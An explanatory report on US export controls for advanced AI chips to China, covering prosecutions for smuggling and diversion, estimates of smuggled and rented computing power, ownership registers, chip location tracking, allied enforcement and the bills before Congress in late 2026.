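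Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Between 2015 and 2021 it had sold about $45 million of design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center. That was another name for China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in February 2015. Some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. One told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

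Cadence paid more than $140 million in total for the criminal and civil cases, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That is about three times the value of the sales, but the payment came ten years after the sales began. Searching the Entity List for the customer's name would have found nothing, but Cadence did not need better ownership data because its own staff knew who the customer really was.

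Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chipmaking equipment, had a customer whose identity was clear: the Chinese foundry SMIC, which BIS had listed in December 2020. According to BIS, Applied Materials then sent ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and from there to SMIC without a licence. The shipments were worth about $126 million. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice their value and the most that BIS could impose.

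GlobalFoundries' penalty for supplying SMIC's affiliate, by contrast, was only about 3 percent of the goods' value. It had reported the mistake itself.

The House committee considers the penalties too weak and complains of "tight statutory caps" on civil fines. A simple calculation supports its concern. If a seller's profit on an illegal sale is half the price and the fine is twice the price, the sale is profitable on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 25 percent. That leaves out prison, legal costs and the possible loss of the right to export, which could matter far more to a large company than the fine. Applied Materials had annual revenue of about $28 billion, so its $252 million penalty was roughly three days' sales.

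### The chip and server cases

The American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern people accused of smuggling. The House committee lists five main cases, and the status given for each comes from its 2026 report.

| Case | What prosecutors alleged | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | A California front company sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
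| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | A Florida property company exported Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in transfers from China | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Warehouse workers relabelled H100s and H200s with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters" | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | One guilty plea, two people charged |
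| Super Micro, March 2026 | A co-founder and two associates diverted servers to China | $2.5 billion | Three people charged |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | Three people tried to order 750 servers for China | $170 million | Three people charged |

Some of the alleged schemes would have matched the older warning signs on BIS's list. A property company buying AI processors resembles BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. In the ALX case, companies in Hong Kong and China paid for the goods, although other companies were the stated users.

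The Super Micro case is more troubling for the new checks. Prosecutors allege that the defendants, one of whom helped found the company, used dummy servers and fabricated documents to deceive compliance auditors. The two-layer check depends on the seller wanting to know the truth about its customer. If senior people at the seller are working for the buyer, as the indictment alleges, a complete file of customer checks may show very little.

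The guilty plea in Operation Gatekeeper came within about 14 months of the first shipments. The Cadence case took far longer, but prosecutors there had to deal with six years of sales and the company's internal messages. All five cases in the table involve false papers or front companies. None depends on who controlled a data centre or rented its chips, so they offer little guidance on how a court would treat a partnership whose documents were accurate. The committee thinks proving a criminal violation is "extremely challenging" and that enforcement agencies lack resources.

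Prosecutors also won a case about know-how in January 2026, when a former Google engineer was found guilty on 14 counts under the law on economic espionage and trade secrets. He had taken more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Because he stole the files, the case does not settle what know-how a company may willingly share with a partner.

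### What Singapore and Malaysia can enforce

Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but its government does not consider itself legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral ones. It can still prosecute people who lie to a supplier. In February 2025, Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud, alleging that they misled the suppliers about where the servers would go. According to the House committee, the scheme used a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life as a false end user.

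A supplier's questions therefore also matter legally outside the United States. If a buyer in Singapore gives a false answer, Singapore may be able to charge the buyer with fraud, even though the American licence requirement has no force there. If the supplier never asked, or was part of the scheme, it may be hard to show that anyone deceived it. Fraud law is also of little use against an opaque partnership that makes no false statement. These limits affect Singapore's inquiry into Megaspeed.

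Since 14 July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a Malaysian permit and has had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. If someone moves a server containing these chips from Johor to Shanghai without a permit, Malaysia can now investigate that as an offence under its own law, without having to enforce an American rule.

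The Malaysian permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips there. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal. An order so much larger than a customer's earlier business would give a seller good reason to ask who was behind it. But if ByteDance only rents the chips, they are not exported from Malaysia. Together the chips have about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the threshold in the American rule.

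Most American allies would also struggle to act against a hidden buyer under their own laws. CSIS found that the European Union and its members have no equivalent of the Entity List and have to use sanctions powers against particular companies. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. At the time of CSIS's survey, no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had. Taiwan did so in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list.

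American officials also need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect goods after a sale. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if inspectors cannot find the company, if it cannot show what happened to the goods, or if the host government does not cooperate. Suppliers then lose most licence exceptions for that customer and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. The company comes off the list once BIS has verified that it is genuine. In China, inspectors may wait weeks or months for permission to visit, according to a letter from House members that the committee quotes, and Chinese security personnel escort them.

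## Do the remedies work, and what do they cost?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips Chinese companies use, so nobody can say precisely how well the controls work. Published figures range from a few hundred chips to well over a million. Much of the spread is because researchers count different things: chips smuggled into China, chips the United States has licensed for sale there, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

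### How many chips?

C4ADS, the group that studied Megaspeed's ownership, counted only chips that appear in documents. Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. The chips were small items in much larger contracts. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, the group also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, and it must be, because this method misses processors that smugglers declare as "adapters".

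*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power has been diverted to China, including cases nobody has discovered. It measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", so a newer chip can count as two or three H100s. It makes two estimates. The first starts from the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts that total, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China, and then scales it up for undetected diversion. Its middle assumption, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find about a quarter of diverted chips. The second estimate multiplies the likely number of dealers in China's grey market by each dealer's likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000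 and 700,000. Combined, they gave 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Estimates of how many chips have been diverted depend more on the assumed detection rate than on any single piece of evidence. If investigators find 80 percent of diverted chips, the true total is a quarter higher than what they have found, and if they find 10 percent, it is ten times as high. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and Megaspeed's share is some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit. If Nvidia is right that it later located "substantially" all of them, the alleged total falls by almost 40 percent. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility.

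Two other estimates are of similar size. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

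The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divided that total by the rated power of a B200 chip and got 1.5 million. If SemiAnalysis meant the power a whole data centre needs, about two kilowatts a chip, the count would be nearer 750,000.

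An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at under half a percent, citing recent court cases, and called it "a drop in the bucket" beside China's existing domestic computing power. But court cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged. In Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, smuggled chips account for about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

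### Rented and licensed chips

Rented computing is probably larger than smuggling and even harder to measure. ChinaTalk added up the overseas data centres that reportedly serve ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and others, then allowed for unreported access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) instead gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The lower limit comes from reported rentals. The upper limit is all the computing power commercially available to rent worldwide, minus what American AI labs use, so Chinese companies would have to rent all of the rest to reach it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese firms.

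Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. The Carnegie account is more convincing, since the chips that train a model need fast links to one another, not to engineers in China.

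The categories can overlap. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on Chinese loan filings. According to the filings, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, and the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

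Licensed sales are the only category with an official record. On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters story, BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

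Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that the records mark approved orders as "not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

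| How Chinese companies got access | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, documents only (C4ADS) | 56 chips and 50 shipments | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Smuggled, including undetected cases (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million H100-equivalents (600,000 to 1.8 million) | As of April 2026 |
| Bought legally before the H200 licences (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 H100-equivalents (395,000 to 570,000) | From 2020 |
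| Licensed since December 2025 | 879,868 chips approved; about 40,000 H200s delivered (Grunewald) | Approvals to May 2026 |

Licensed sales are the least opaque of these, because the government has a record of the buyer and the quantity. But even for licensed sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries, an accusation that no court has examined.

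ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies and smuggled chips about a sixth. A remedy that only keeps chips out of China therefore does not stop rentals, the larger of these two sources.

### Ownership rules and public registers

Ownership rules such as the Affiliates Rule, which Washington suspended as part of its trade truce with Beijing, spare officials from listing every new subsidiary. They work best when a restricted company doesn't try to hide its involvement. A company that does try can use the fixed ownership test to choose a partner that the rule doesn't cover.

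Nvidia required large buyers to show at least three years of corporate records and to prove that most of their managers and owners were not Chinese nationals, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised by the Korean news site inews24. Chinese firms then used overseas companies to pass these checks. Megaspeed was an older company that had been renamed, so it had a history to show. An old company is less help when a supplier asks instead where the money came from and who will use the chips.

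A public register of beneficial owners would let the supplier independently check what a customer says about its ownership. Britain has had one since 2016. Companies there must name people who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise exercise significant influence or control. That definition could cover a 49 percent owner with a veto, whom the Affiliates Rule would miss.

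Britain's register of company controllers also has gaps. For most foreign owners, it lists the individuals behind the company rather than the company itself, so it may name nobody when the foreign company at the top of a chain has many small shareholders. Ordinary lenders do not count as controllers. Until a 2023 law gave the registrar power to check filings, it accepted most of what companies told it.

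Few other countries go as far. The European Union's top court ruled in November 2022 that opening such registers to everyone violated privacy, and EU law now gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. In the United States, the Treasury exempted American-formed companies from reporting their owners in March 2025, and that exemption would cover front companies like the ones prosecutors describe in California and Florida. Singapore collects the names of companies' controllers but lets only public agencies search them. Its police can therefore look up the declared controllers of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's owner, but a server maker deciding whether to sell to Megaspeed cannot.

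No known chip case began with a beneficial-ownership register, so the argument for these registers rests mostly on what they contain. The most revealing public record in the Megaspeed affair was Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex, a secured-loan record rather than an ownership filing. Such records can help show who has power over a company, and many countries already publish them.

### Inspections and chips that report their location

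An inspection can show whether chips are in a data centre on the day of the visit. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed was useful because it located only about 86,000 of 136,000 chips, and Nvidia then had to explain the gap. But Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. Inspectors can also mistake dummy servers for real ones, and prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants used such dummies.

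Some checks don't require a site visit. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the Super Micro servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller who had asked for the electricity contract would probably have found the problem before shipping.

Chips that report their location would allow continuous checks instead of occasional visits. One method uses the speed of light. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a coded message to a chip across the border in Johor, and the reply arrives two milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip cannot be more than about 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its reply with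 a secret key, or another machine in Johor could answer for it. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a distant chip cannot look close unless someone extracts the key.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms Congress wants "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since weakened that objection. According to Eastland, it announced on 30 November 2026 that independent cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits. This shows that Nvidia considers tracking workable for customers who cooperate, but the software has not yet been tested against customers who tamper with it.

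Software can also reveal chips by accident. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips inside the network of state-owned China Telecom, using an Nvidia monitoring tool that data centres sometimes leave reachable from outside. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

Location tracking, like an inspection, cannot detect remote use of the chips. It also works only if the seller or a government acts on the data, and Nvidia would be monitoring its own customers.

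### Enforcement with other governments

American officials need local police to search a warehouse in Johor or Taipei. Taiwanese prosecutors have accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which reached China, using papers that gave Japan as the destination. One of the companies involved was an approved buyer of such chips. The police discovered the scheme while investigating drug smuggling. The case is before the courts. If the charges hold, an ally's police will have found a scheme that the suppliers' screening missed.

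Governments can also compare customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese law does not forbid trade in these chips, so an importer in China has less reason to hide them from customs than an exporter in Malaysia does. Part of the $3.2 billion gap could come from goods that passed through Malaysia or from different product codes. Still, investigators could use the gap to decide which shipments to examine first.

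In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July. The requirement helped, but smugglers can change their route. India appears in C4ADS's shipment records but is not among the five countries where BIS began requiring licences in November 2026.

### Would looser controls keep China dependent?

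The Trump administration argued that selling H200s to Chinese companies would give them less reason to build their own chips. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes the same argument. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 law on satellite exports argues in Townhall that the new bills could likewise push customers towards foreign suppliers. He cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, up from over 300,000 a year earlier.

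Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that H200 sales could keep China dependent "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). Beijing's behaviour supports him, since an American offer to sell does not create dependence if the Chinese government tells companies to buy elsewhere. China restricted imports of the weaker H20 chip after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025. After the H200 decision, Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance.

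Supporters of strict controls also doubt that Huawei is close to replacing Nvidia. In a December letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that controls on chipmaking equipment and memory had stopped Chinese factories from making AI chips at scale, and cited a report that Beijing was rationing factory capacity. Testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) calls the shortage the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

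These numbers are compatible with Huawei's rapid growth. Huawei can take over the Chinese market while remaining a minor producer by world standards, and chip bans can speed up its sales while equipment controls limit its output. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People who expect powerful AI to matter most in the next few years focus on the computing power China lacks now, while those who expect a long contest worry more about the chip industry China will have in ten years. Much of that industry, though, would probably exist under either policy.

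The case for dependence is stronger for renting. Chinese companies have chosen Nvidia chips abroad in large numbers without their government's encouragement, and they write software for them. SemiAnalysis favours letting them rent from trusted providers under American oversight, so that officials could monitor their use and cut them off. This works only if the provider knows who the customer is, so it could cover a company like Alibaba renting under its own name but not through a reseller.

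### Who pays for the checks

Rules against hidden partners mostly burden companies that have none. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 customers, and 20 of them secretly work for a restricted firm. Even if its screening flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags only one in ten of the others, it will flag 98 honest customers along with the 18 guilty ones. About five in six of the companies the provider delays or turns away will have done nothing wrong.

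The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever most customers are honest. Better information reduces it, because customers who can easily prove who owns them escape suspicion sooner. This is the strongest practical argument for registers and reported locations. Without that information, a seller who faces strict liability has good reason to drop a small customer instead of investigating it. Start-ups with foreign investors often lack the lawyers and track record that large companies have, as chip designers found when TSMC held up shipments to check their status.

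American export controls impose burdens that partner countries did not choose. For example, Malaysian cloud companies now need licences that their American competitors in Malaysia do not. A company that needs American technology may comply because it has to, but officials who resent a rule are less likely to volunteer the customs records and police time that joint enforcement requires.

This conflict is sharpest over chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML expects China to supply about 20 percent of its revenue this year. One of the bills before Congress would have American officials negotiate with allies for a period, then impose the controls on foreign suppliers whether or not the allies agree. Negotiators have softened the bill a little, so that ASML's staff would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

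### The bills before Congress

Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader who needed to agree, had approved adding three chip bills to the final defence authorisation act. The bills are likely to become law because Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but at the time leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

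| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas | Agreed for the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence act |
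| Match Act | Extend limits on chipmaking tools to allies' companies, after negotiations | Agreed for the defence act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote access itself | Passed the House in January; awaiting the Senate |

As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would have treated chip sales somewhat like arms sales, giving Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January over Sacks's objections (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The remote-access provisions matter most for opaque partnerships. If they survive, they could give a statutory basis to the November rule, which some lawyers think exceeds BIS's authority.

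Whom such a law favours can depend on how it defines an ally. In June the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, drafted an amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) that counts any country BIS had in Country Group A on 1 January 2026 as an "allied country". The United Arab Emirates joined that group only in July. If the final text uses the same date, the UAE would not get whatever advantage the law gives to allies, despite the status it had just negotiated.

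The BIS STRENGTH Act, which would give BIS more staff, has had less attention. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that the bill's supporters were still trying to build momentum. The bill may matter more than that suggests, because every other remedy depends on officials reading licence applications, visiting sites and following up alarms. As reported, none of the three bills in the defence package would restore the Affiliates Rule or make a data centre's owners public.

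Nvidia and the White House got a chip measure removed from last year's defence act, and the administration normally lobbies for changes at this final stage. This time it had helped draft parts of the AI Overwatch Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Any bill that fails would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which begins on 3 January. The likely Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has said he strongly supports the Senate's chip restrictions.
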